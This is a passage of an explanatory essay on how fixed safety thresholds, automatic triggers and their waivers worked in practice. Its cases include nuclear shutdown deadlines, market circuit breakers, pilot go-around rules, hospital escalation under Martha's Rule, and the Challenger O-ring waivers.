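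Removing the inhibition would probably not have been enough, because several gas alarms did reach the bridge. The detectors at the engines' air intakes could not shut the engines down automatically, and the officer on watch had no training or procedure for doing it by hand. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. But an automatic shutdown would also have carried a serious risk, because the engines powered the system that held the rig in place above the well. Without them, the rig could have drifted and damaged its connection to the well.

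The crew had also bypassed an automatic device. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the set of valves meant to seal the well, used air pressure to keep gas out, and its power was supposed to cut off if that pressure fell. Opening the panel's doors could also trigger the cut-off, so the crew left it in bypass. A colleague had told the chief electrician that it had been bypassed for five years and that the whole fleet did the same. Investigators could not establish what ignited the gas, so nobody knows whether this bypass contributed. A time limit on the bypass would at least have made someone either fix the problem with the doors or keep signing to renew the bypass.

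### The shutdown clock at a nuclear reactor

US nuclear rules also apply triggers to the safety equipment itself. When an emergency pump breaks down, the reactor loses part of its protection, even if nothing dangerous has happened yet. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires the specifications in each reactor's licence to state the lowest level of equipment performance at which the reactor can run safely. If the equipment falls below that level, the operating company must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow.

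The remedy usually has a deadline. Under one specification in the NRC's records, if one emergency service water loop stops working, the company has 72 hours to restore it. Safety equipment such as the backup diesel generators relies on this water. The table shows the deadlines for a fault discovered at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

| Deadline | Time since discovery | What the specification requires |
|---|---|---|
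| Thursday, 9 a.m. | 72 hours | The loop is working again, or the shutdown clock starts |
| Thursday, 9 p.m. | 84 hours | Hot shutdown: the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot |
| Friday, 9 p.m. | 108 hours | Cold shutdown: the reactor has cooled |

The company can run the reactor during the first three days because it still has another loop. Suppose each loop fails in 1% of emergencies, independently of the other. The plant would lose this water in one emergency in 10,000 with both loops in service, and in one in 100 with one under repair. The deadline limits how long the reactor runs with the weaker protection, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's most serious liquidity findings stayed open for sixteen months. A general NRC rule sets shorter deadlines for situations that no individual specification covers. It gives the company one hour to reach hot standby, six more to reach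 hot shutdown and another 30 to reach cold shutdown.

People still carry out the shutdown, but the default is to stop. The rule is even stricter when a reactor exceeds a safety limit, such as a maximum pressure that protects a barrier against radiation. The company must shut down the reactor and cannot restart it until the regulator, the NRC, agrees, so the people losing money during the stoppage cannot end it themselves. The NRC can still allow extra time, as it did for an inspection at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2001.

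### When shutting down is the greater risk

A required shutdown can be dangerous. In February 1982 the McGuire 1 reactor lost its high-pressure injection pumps. The specifications called for a fairly rapid shutdown, but shutting down might have required the same pumps. NRC's *Technical Specification Requirements for Plant Shutdown* describes how analysts studied the general problem by comparing two options for a different type of reactor that had lost two backup cooling systems: shutting down immediately, or continuing to run while the crew made repairs.

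| Course of action | Estimated core damage, per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | 3.5 |
| Run on for 1 day | 2.2 |
| Run on for 1.5 days | 3.2 |
| Run on for 2 days | 4.3 |

Shutting the reactor down and keeping it running both carry a risk that it will lose its main water supply while the backups are out. The analysts put that risk at 0.25% for the act of shutting down and 0.16% for each day of running. On these figures, shutting down is safer only if repairs take more than about a day and a half. The NRC thought the underlying method overstated the danger about thirtyfold, but dividing every figure by 30 does not change which option is safer. The ranking depends heavily on the 0.25%, which was estimated from little data.

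The NRC let companies depart from their specifications in an emergency. Commenters had discussed whether the rule should define exactly when this was allowed, but the NRC decided that such detail would defeat the rule's purpose because nobody could foresee every case. The exception is sensible for rare combinations of faults, but it requires someone under pressure to judge whether the situation is an emergency, and a fixed deadline avoids that kind of judgment.

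### Halting a falling stock market

Exchanges use automatic triggers called circuit breakers to stop trading when share prices fall sharply. In the United States, these are based on how far the S&P 500, an index of large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% pauses trading in all shares for 15 minutes, unless it comes in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. The pauses give traders time to absorb news and find buyers, but prices can keep falling when trading resumes.

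The index reached the first level on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

| Day in March 2020 | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|
| 9 March | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had paused. It never fell to the second level, although it came within about a percentage point of it on 16 March.

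China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening. They said it had not caused the fall but had a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell because they fear a halt will stop them from selling later.

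This effect doesn't occur in the tank, where the pressure rises at the same speed wherever the engineers set the trip point. In a market, the people who move the indicator know the threshold. Suppose a fund has to raise cash by tonight and the index is down 6%. If the market is about to close, the fund has to sell now at almost any price, which pushes the index closer to 7%.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile, and so make its own threshold more likely to be reached, even when all investors behave rationally. The evidence for this magnet effect in real markets is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) examined daily limits on individual shares in Taiwan. It found that prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but found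 only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect in March 2020 and concluded that the pauses had calmed the market. However, the group's own members ran the system it was judging, and it had only four days to study. It is also hard to prove that a magnet effect occurred, because bad news can drive prices through a threshold whether or not traders fear a halt.

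The spacing of China's thresholds was probably a large part of the problem. After the first pause, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry. In New York on 27 October 1997, trading similarly paused for half an hour after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points. The index then lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market early. The two levels were falls of about 4.5% and 7%, almost the same as China's. The exchanges moved them much further apart the following year, and the first two US levels are now 6 percentage points apart.

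China's first threshold was also low for such a volatile market. The CSI 300 had fallen by more than 5% on several days in 2015, while the S&P 500 had not closed down 7% on any day between the end of 2008 and March 2020. Traders have more reason to plan around a trigger that is reached often.

### Money released by a forecast

By default, aid agencies do nothing until a disaster has happened. Under pre-agreed finance, donors and agencies decide beforehand which forecast counts as a trigger, what plan it starts and what money will pay for it. When the forecast reaches the threshold, the agency does not have to launch an appeal.

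According to Chatham House, such schemes released $111 million in 2024 from pools totalling $248 million and reached 17 million people. That is about $6.50 a person, which may pay for a warning, some animal feed or a little cash, but could not replace a lost house or harvest.

When floods threatened Bangladesh in July 2020, the United Nations used two triggers. A forecast about ten days ahead started preparations, and a firmer one about five days ahead released the help. Families received about $53 each by mobile phone. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared them with similar families who had not received the money. The families who were paid were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and were still eating better three months later. The comparison shows that the cash helped, but not how much of the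 benefit came from paying it early, because the other families did not receive the same sum after the flood.

Jaime and colleagues find wider evidence that early help can improve food security and protect belongings and livelihoods, but they also find that these programmes struggle in conflicts and where data is scarce. A cyclone suits a fixed trigger because it has a track, a wind speed and a date. A drought develops over months, and prices, politics and fighting can all affect whether it becomes a famine. Chatham House reports that uncertain forecasts can delay action on slow disasters such as drought, and that late payments sometimes undermine early action even after the trigger has worked.

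### Luxembourg, July 2021

The floods of July 2021 were the most damaging disaster in Luxembourg's records. Jeff Da Costa of the University of Reading and colleagues reconstructed the forecasts and the official response. European and national forecasts had shown a high probability of extreme rain and flooding, in some cases up to a week ahead. The water administration and the weather service had this information, but emergency measures depended on formal thresholds that the situation had not yet reached. By the time it reached them, evacuating people and installing flood gates had become much harder.

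Da Costa thinks the system failed because it gave nobody the authority to interpret the early signs together and act on them. He does not blame the forecasters or individual agencies, which he thinks probably did as much as their mandates allowed. Luxembourg, unlike Germany and Belgium, held no formal inquiry, so there is less evidence to check his account against. His account also starts from a week that ended in a flood. To judge whether officials should have acted, we would need to know how often similar forecasts were not followed by a flood.

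The cost-loss rule can help officials act early without evacuating a town for every storm. Suppose that installing flood gates costs 1, an evacuation costs 10, and either would prevent harm worth 20. The gates are worth installing when the probability of a flood exceeds 5%, but evacuation is justified only above 50%. If officials use the 50% threshold for both measures, they will leave the gates in storage during a week when the probability is 30%. The two-stage trigger in Bangladesh avoided this by putting the cheaper step first.

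### Latest and earliest times to act

Automatic action helps most when stopping is safe, as it is at the tank, and people could not respond in time. If the pressure could rise from normal to bursting in five minutes, too fast for a manager to be reached by phone, an automatic trip would be worth having even if most of its stoppages were unnecessary. Automatic action is less useful with a week's notice of a possible flood, because officials have time to check the forecast and a wrong evacuation does far more harm than a wrongly closed valve.

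A fixed trigger delays action when people treat it as the earliest time they may act. The nuclear clock sets only a latest time, so a company that finds a broken loop on Monday morning has until Thursday to repair it, but can start shutting down on Monday afternoon if the fault looks worse than expected. In Luxembourg, by contrast, officials could not order the main measures until the situation had crossed the thresholds.

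The same threshold could have served as a backstop if the rules had also let a named official order cheaper measures sooner. That official would sometimes put up flood gates for a storm that missed. Unless ministers had accepted these false alarms beforehand, the official would have a strong reason to wait for the formal threshold, since nobody can criticise a decision that the rules required.

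## Rules that leave the last step to a person

Officials in Luxembourg lacked the authority to act before a threshold was reached. Airline pilots have the authority to act and a written instruction to do so at a numerical threshold, but they follow that instruction only about 3% of the time. Hospitals also rely on staff to act when a patient's readings cross a threshold. Pilots and hospital staff make these decisions often enough for researchers to count their responses.

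### The rule for an unstable approach

An aircraft that comes in too fast or too high may touch down far along the runway and run off the end. Flying 10% too fast adds about 20% to the distance needed to land. Airlines therefore define a stabilised approach, in which the aircraft is in the right state to land while it is still some way above the ground. *Stable Approach Guidance* (Huff, Zotter and colleagues, 2025), written for the safety auditor WYVERN, lists criteria for such an approach.

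| What the crew checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| Path | Close to the correct glide path and lined up with the runway, with only small corrections |
| Configuration | Wheels and flaps set for landing |
| Speed | Between the reference landing speed and 10 knots above it |
| Descent | No faster than 1,000 feet a minute |
| Thrust | Steady, at a setting that holds the target speed |

Guidelines from the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation call for an immediate go-around if a landing approach becomes unstable below 1,000 feet when pilots are flying by instruments, or below 500 feet in clear conditions. In a go-around, the pilots add power, climb away and usually try to land again.

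The written rule makes abandoning the landing the default, but an aircraft on approach will keep descending and land unless one of the pilots speaks up. At 500 feet, descending at 1,000 feet a minute, the crew has half a minute before touchdown.

### How often crews go around

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, cites earlier analyses in which 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable and crews continued 95% to 97% of those to a landing. At the upper figures, 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would abandon 120 of them. Airlines that tracked their own compliance gave similar figures off the record, except for a couple that reported close to 100% compliance, which, if accurate, shows that crews can follow the rule to abandon unstable approaches.

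The figures depend on what counts as unstable. Most airline policies require a go-around when a single limit is exceeded, but many monitoring programmes report only approaches that break more than one, and an FAA data-sharing programme counts only those that break more than two. *Pilots Risk Lives Rather Than Abort Bad Landings*, on the travel website Jetsetter Guide, attributes a newer estimate to an FAA advisory committee. In that estimate, about 10% of approaches are unstable and crews abandon about 0.5% of those. The share of unstable approaches is much higher than in earlier figures, probably because it includes milder ones, which crews have less reason to abandon, so compliance may not have fallen.

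### What pilots said about why

The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots for Blajev and Curtis. In the previous five years, about half had both gone around from an unstable approach and landed from another. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe either their latest such go-around or their latest such landing.

| Pilots' accounts | Went around | Landed |
|---|---|---|
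| How risky or unmanageable the instability seemed (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Clear conditions | 73% | 85% |
| Wind shear, a sudden change in wind | 20% | 13% |
| Contaminated runway | 12% | 6% |
| Influence of pressure from colleagues (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Influence of commercial pressure (1 to 4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Influence of company pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Reluctance to deal with the demands of a go-around (1 to 4) | 1.44 | 1.63 |

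The pilots who landed and those who did not differed most, by far, in how dangerous the approach seemed to them. Those who landed saw less danger, and had some reason to, because they met wind shear and contaminated runways less often. They also reported slightly more pressure from colleagues and schedules, but both groups rated it low.

Blajev and Curtis argue that pilots ignore the policy partly because they find its criteria unrealistic. Pilots generally thought they should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but could still correct their speed and descent rate at about 500. In the randomised comparison, agreement with company policy was almost the same in both groups, at 4.29 out of 6 for pilots who went around and 4.24 for those who landed. Disagreement with the policy may therefore help explain why compliance is low everywhere, but it does little to explain why a pilot sometimes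 goes around and sometimes lands.

Random assignment made the two groups of pilots similar, but it did not control for differences between their approaches. The events had happened about three years earlier on average, and a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less alarming than it felt at the time. The survey therefore shows which factors were associated with landing, but not how far they caused the decision.

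Fear of punishment for going around seems a poor explanation for why pilots land from unstable approaches. No more than 7% of any group said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43% to 50% said it reprimanded them for flying unstable approaches. Pilots who landed mostly described the landing as normal, but they also tended to agree that they should not have decided to land. Their agreement scored 4.15 out of 6, compared with 1.43 among pilots who had gone around and were rating their own decision.

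Their managers often did not know how rare compliance was. Only 32% of the 128 managers in a second survey claimed to know the industry's rate, and their estimates averaged 20%. The rates that managers reported from their own airline's flight data averaged 44%. Blajev and Curtis suspect that most of these figures were too high, though they had no access to the data behind them. More than a third of the managers disagreed that they debriefed every crew that had broken the policy. The sample is small because most managers who opened the survey did not complete it, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

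### The risks of going around

Pilots who continue an unstable approach can argue that most such landings end safely and that a go-around has its own dangers. Blajev and Curtis accept that a crew should go around only when landing is the riskier choice. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around about 290 times per 100,000 approaches. If they also abandoned the 3,880 unstable approaches per 100,000 that they now continue, go-arounds would become about 14 times as common.

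Crews are often out of practice at go-arounds. A short-haul pilot may fly one or two a year, and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years. About one in ten reported go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running short of fuel. At that rate, full compliance would add nearly 400 such outcomes per 100,000 approaches. The true figure would probably be lower, because crews are more likely to report an eventful go-around and would improve with practice.

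Blajev and Curtis also reviewed 64 go-arounds from published investigations between 2000 and 2012, and judged that 43 carried real risk. Nine ended in fatal accidents. Crews had delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases, compared with 8% of the moderate-risk ones. This suggests that a crew which intends to go around should do it early, though the cases were not a random sample.

Approach and landing account for about 65% of accidents, and one analysis concluded that a go-around would have prevented more than 80% of those. Blajev and Curtis infer that going around could prevent about half of all accidents. Their estimate is based on accidents, so it doesn't measure how many harmless landings crews would have to abandon for each accident avoided. Of the landings in which an aircraft left the runway, 52% followed a stable approach. Those flights would have passed a check at 500 feet,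 so their crews would have had to go around later, when the aircraft was almost on the ground.

The argument remains unsettled because neither side knows how the chance of a serious accident after continuing an unstable approach compares with the chance after going around from an equally unstable one. The balance surely differs between an aircraft that is 12 knots fast above a long, dry runway and one that is 25 knots fast above a short, wet one, but a rule with a single limit treats them alike.

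### What airlines changed

Blajev and Curtis proposed separating the point by which an approach should be stable from the point at which the crew must go around if the approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a set of slides about the study on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets out three checks.

| Height | State of the aircraft | If it is not in that state |
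|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Should have its wheels and flaps set for landing | The crew says so and corrects it |
| 500 feet | Should be stable | The crew says so and corrects it |
| 300 feet | Must be stable | The crew goes around |

This moves the binding threshold closer to the point at which pilots themselves see danger, but leaves less time to act. An aircraft descending at 1,000 feet a minute would reach the ground 18 seconds after passing 300 feet. The crew makes a call at each check on every approach, so a missing call is itself a sign that something is wrong. The pilot without the final decision makes the call and only states a fact, which is easier for a junior first officer than challenging a captain's judgement. The study's reviewers wanted an operational trial before the Foundation formally adopted the new guidelines.

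From June 2013 to May 2015, one airline set targets for compliance and investigated every unstable approach that its crews continued. ICAO's slides include no compliance rate for the airline before or after, so they are evidence that an airline can run such a scheme but not that it works.

Blajev and Curtis thought that automatic alerts might do more than any other change, because pilots respond quickly and predictably to a recorded voice that states a fact. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested a digital assistant of this kind with several airline pilots in a research simulator and found that it helped them comply with the go-around rule. The effect could be smaller in service, where flights carry passengers and have schedules to keep. Huff and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that go-arounds from grossly unstable approaches were still unnecessarily rare on real flights. They also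 warned that overly conservative criteria do more harm than good.

### Calling a team to the bedside

Hospital staff use an early-warning score to spot patients who are getting worse. The score shows how far signs such as heart rate and temperature are from normal, and staff should escalate when it reaches a set level. Many hospitals have a rapid response team for this purpose, known in Australia as a medical emergency team. The team comes to the ward before the patient's heart stops, but a nurse or doctor has to call it.

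The largest early test was the MERIT trial (2005), in 23 Australian hospitals. Researchers randomised whole hospitals because a medical emergency team serves every ward. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes a timetable of two months of measurement, four months of training staff to use the new team, and six months with the team in operation. The control hospitals kept their existing cardiac arrest teams. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

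The trial found no significant benefit. According to *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, the trial had too few hospitals, and too much variation between them, to detect a moderate effect. The combined outcome may also have hidden some benefit, because a team that recognises sick patients sooner might prevent deaths but send more patients to intensive care, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

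Staff may also have called too rarely. Hospitals in the trial made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions. In the study of surgical patients, a single hospital that had spent twelve months preparing made 48.7 per 1,000, and long-term mortality was lower. Patients recovering from major surgery are more likely to deteriorate than the average patient, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But a trial like MERIT tests every step from the measurement to the treatment, so its result cannot show whether the team was ineffective or staff did not call a team that would have helped.

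In *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, Tobin and Santamaria (2012) used records from hospitals across Melbourne and found lower mortality after a team had been in service for two years. They adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and other factors. The delay would make sense if staff need time to get used to calling the team, although hospitals may have improved in other ways over the same period.

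### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills died in 2021 at age 13, after developing sepsis in a London hospital that was treating her for a pancreatic injury from a cycling accident. Her family had repeatedly warned staff that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care sooner.

Under Martha's Rule, which English hospitals began to adopt in 2024, patients, families and staff can call for an urgent review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. A call triggers a required review, but callers cannot insist on a particular treatment. The reviewer must be independent of the team treating the patient. Staff should also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

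NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers the 19 months from September 2024.

| Caller | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Reviewers transferred the patient to intensive care or other specialist care after 574 calls, and made another change to treatment after 1,930. About two-thirds of calls did not concern acute deterioration, and many of those were about poor communication. Under the cost-loss rule, answering every call is worthwhile as long as the benefit of each transfer is more than about 23 times the burden of a review, even if the other changes in treatment are worth nothing. This assumes that these patients would not otherwise have been transferred in time. Nobody knows how many would have been, because the figures have no comparison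 group.

From June 2025, hospitals also recorded whether the patient's early-warning score before the call had been high enough to require escalation. Of 2,255 calls about deterioration with a recorded score, 1,816 (81%) concerned patients whose score was below that level. Reviewers changed the care of 69% of these patients. The 81% is not the share of deteriorating patients that the score misses, because families have no reason to call when a score is high and staff respond, so these patients are mostly absent from the data.

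The other 439 calls are closer to the pilots' case. The score had reached the level for escalation, and someone still felt the need to use Martha's Rule. Reviewers changed the care of 82% of these patients. Some ward teams may already have asked for help and been waiting for it, so 439 is an upper limit on how often staff in this group did not respond to a high score. The count also leaves out any patient with a high score for whom nobody called.

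The rule is still little used for the size of the health service. Hospitals received 1,180 calls in March 2026, compared with about 1.5 million admissions a month nationally. The Independent's *The ‘life-saving’ impact Martha’s Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026) reports that only about one person in three knows of the process. Use is growing, and Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) puts the total at 19,177 calls by July 2026. Ronny Cheung, a senior doctor at a London hospital trust, told South West Londoner that the rule was a last resort, and that scores and daily questions should eventually reduce the need for it. A national evaluation will study outcomes and staffing, according to NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026).

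### Why people carry on

When pilots and ward staff wait instead of acting on a warning, usually no harm follows. Suppose a pilot flies 300 approaches a year for 30 years, 4% of them are unstable, and one in 10,000 unstable approaches (an invented figure) ends in an accident if the crew continues. The pilot could continue all 360 unstable approaches and have a 96% chance of retiring without an accident. Blajev and Curtis call the resulting habit the "normalization of deviance". This explanation fits the pilots' low ratings of risk, but nobody has followed pilots over time to see whether each safe landing makes the next go-around less likely.

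People may hesitate to act because the drawbacks of acting are easy to see. A go-around uses fuel and delays the passengers. A call to the emergency team takes doctors away from other patients and may look like an admission that the ward cannot cope. In aviation, the survey only weakly supports this explanation, because pilots rated commercial pressure and their own reluctance as minor influences, though people may underrate such influences when they describe their own decisions. For hospitals, neither the MERIT figures nor the data on Martha's Rule measure what staff feared when they did not call.

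A third possibility is that the people deciding are already committed to a plan. The pilots have spent half an hour preparing to land, and the ward team has settled on a diagnosis. Among pilots who described a go-around, 56% recalled a crew member prompting one, compared with 13% of those who landed. In hospitals, independent reviewers changed the care of 58% of patients whose calls concerned acute deterioration. Both figures are consistent with commitment, but both have other possible explanations. Crew members may speak up more when an approach is plainly dangerous, and reviewers may bring skills or equipment that the ward lacked.

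Martha's Rule deals with commitment to a plan by bringing in someone who did not make it. An airline cannot send a second crew to an aircraft at 500 feet, but it can stop the more committed pilot from overruling the other. Huff and colleagues advise crews to go around whenever either pilot doubts that the landing will be safe, so a first officer with doubts does not have to persuade the captain.

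## Limits that were waived, raised or remeasured

A pilot who lands from an unstable approach breaks the rule, but managers with more time can change what a rule requires so that nobody appears to break it. At the chemical plant, with the pressure at 8.5 bar, the directors could waive the 8 bar limit for the day, raise it to 9 bar, or postpone the stoppage until the next planned maintenance. They could also change how they measure pressure so that the same tank gives a lower reading.

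Official inquiries have documented a case of each kind: a waived limit on the space shuttle, a postponed shutdown at a reactor in Ohio and a new risk measure at JPMorgan. In each case it matters who could approve the override, what evidence that person needed, and whether overriding the limit was easier than obeying it.

### Seal damage on the space shuttle

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets. The primary ring was supposed to hold in the burning gas, and the second was a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch either ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the damage to the rings flight by flight in its 1986 report.

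| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F (21°C) | A primary ring had lost 0.053 inches, the most ever found in a joint between booster segments |
| February 1984 | 57°F (14°C) | Primary rings had eroded on both boosters |
| January 1985 | 53°F (12°C) | Gas had passed four primary rings, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time |
| April 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 |
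| October 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | Gas had passed two primary rings in joints between segments |

NASA and Thiokol responded by working out how much damage they could accept. After the February 1984 flight, they relied on a calculation that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and on a test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so they kept flying with a margin of about 5%. The calculation assumed that the primary ring would seal, which is why the ring from April 1985 could lose nearly twice the calculated maximum.

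### Six waivers in a row

Thiokol discovered the April damage in late June 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on all later flights. Under Marshall's definition, a serious problem blocked launches until engineers had resolved it or there was "sufficient rationale" to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy could decide himself whether the second condition was met, and he waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

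He told the Commission that to justify a waiver, the project had to show that the latest damage was within its past experience and that the earlier analysis still held. But every damaged shuttle that landed safely added to that experience, so the standard became easier to meet as the damage accumulated.

Mulloy also had a technical explanation for the April failure. Technicians had tested the nozzle joint for leaks at 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure at which putty in the joint could hide a faulty ring. Testing at 200 would expose such a ring, and this helped to justify the waivers. But the stronger test also blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings, so it had probably made erosion more common. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints had risen from 12% to 56% when the test pressure went from 50 to 100, and it reached 88% at 200.

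NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers, but those managers did not know about this one or its waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem on its tracking system, although it was not fully solved. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to". Marshall's director of engineering had wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy said he rejected the request, but staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Because the system no longer showed an open problem, Challenger flew five days later without a recorded waiver.

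Waiving the constraint took only a presentation at a review, whereas some of the permanent repairs would have taken several years. The safe landings were weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would be a 78% chance of six safe flights in a row. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the process to Russian roulette.

### The night before the launch

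On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold rubber O-rings would be too stiff to seal the booster joints in time. In their bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight.

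George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch limit on the eve of a flight, and that it might ground the shuttle until April. His objection had some merit, because a limit proposed during an argument has less authority than one agreed beforehand. But earlier that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, which would have caused little disruption.

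The engineers could not say how likely the seals were to fail. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, during which one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to put on his "management hat". Lund withdrew his objection, and Thiokol recommended the launch. He later told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", whereas normally the contractor had to prove that it was ready. Because the data were inconclusive, the side that had to prove its case was bound to lose.

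The flight records contained better evidence than anyone presented that night. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

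Late that night, Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about a different limit. The weather at sea was outside the written criteria for recovering the boosters, so NASA might lose some parachutes and other parts. Aldrich accepted that risk. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, because no written launch limit covered joint temperature and he considered the matter settled at his own level. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

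Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F recommendation.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade studying the Challenger records. She began by looking for misconduct, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her plan to start from the rule violations the Commission had identified. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, which allowed waivers.

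Vaughan described a repeating cycle in which engineers found unexpected damage, formally recognised it as a risk, studied it, found grounds to accept it and approved the next flight. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next case. She called this the normalisation of deviance, which NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises as a gradual redefinition of the abnormal as normal. Vaughan linked it to a culture of production pressure, hierarchy and rule-following. If she is right, following the existing rules more strictly would not have saved Challenger, because the rules permitted each waiver.

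Her critics think this lets the managers off too lightly. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1999 that managers had exercised power over engineers in making the decision, and that a cultural explanation tends to hide this. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, the Commission had also judged the managers more harshly, concluding that they knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident.

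The record partly supports these critics, because several engineers never accepted the damage as normal. In 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the joint unchanged. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in July 1985 that a failure could kill the crew. That October, a colleague began a report on the slow pace of repairs with the word "HELP!". The Commission found that Thiokol's management changed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer.

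Vaughan's account explains the six waivers better than the final night. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly in normal temperatures, because tests suggested the backup ring would work in the first moments after ignition. On the final night, however, the engineers objected openly and their managers overruled them.

The official report on the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia applied the same idea to the foam that had repeatedly struck the shuttle's wings. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter herself, so it is weaker confirmation than it seems.

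### A later date at Davis-Besse

In 2001 staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, drafted an order for the Davis-Besse reactor to shut down by 31 December for an inspection. Operators of similar reactors had found cracks in the tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel, and a broken tube could let cooling water escape. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March. The NRC dropped the order and accepted a shutdown on 16 February, roughly halfway between the two dates.

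In March 2002 workers repairing one of the tubes found a cavity in the lid. According to CBS News, boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten almost all the way through six inches of steel, leaving little more than a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The reactor stayed shut for more than two years.

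The NRC was more independent than Mulloy, because it did not own the reactor or have a schedule to keep. But it had no guidance on when to order a shutdown. GAO found that staff used guidance meant for changes to a plant's licence, did not always follow it and kept poor records of how they applied it. They underestimated the risk, but even their estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. Three engineers GAO consulted thought the reasons for the delay "lacked credibility".

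In December 2002, the NRC's own inspector general found that the delay was due in large part to a wish to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses. The inspector general also found that the NRC appeared to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, when the proper test was whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. The same reversal of the burden of proof had decided the argument over launching Challenger.

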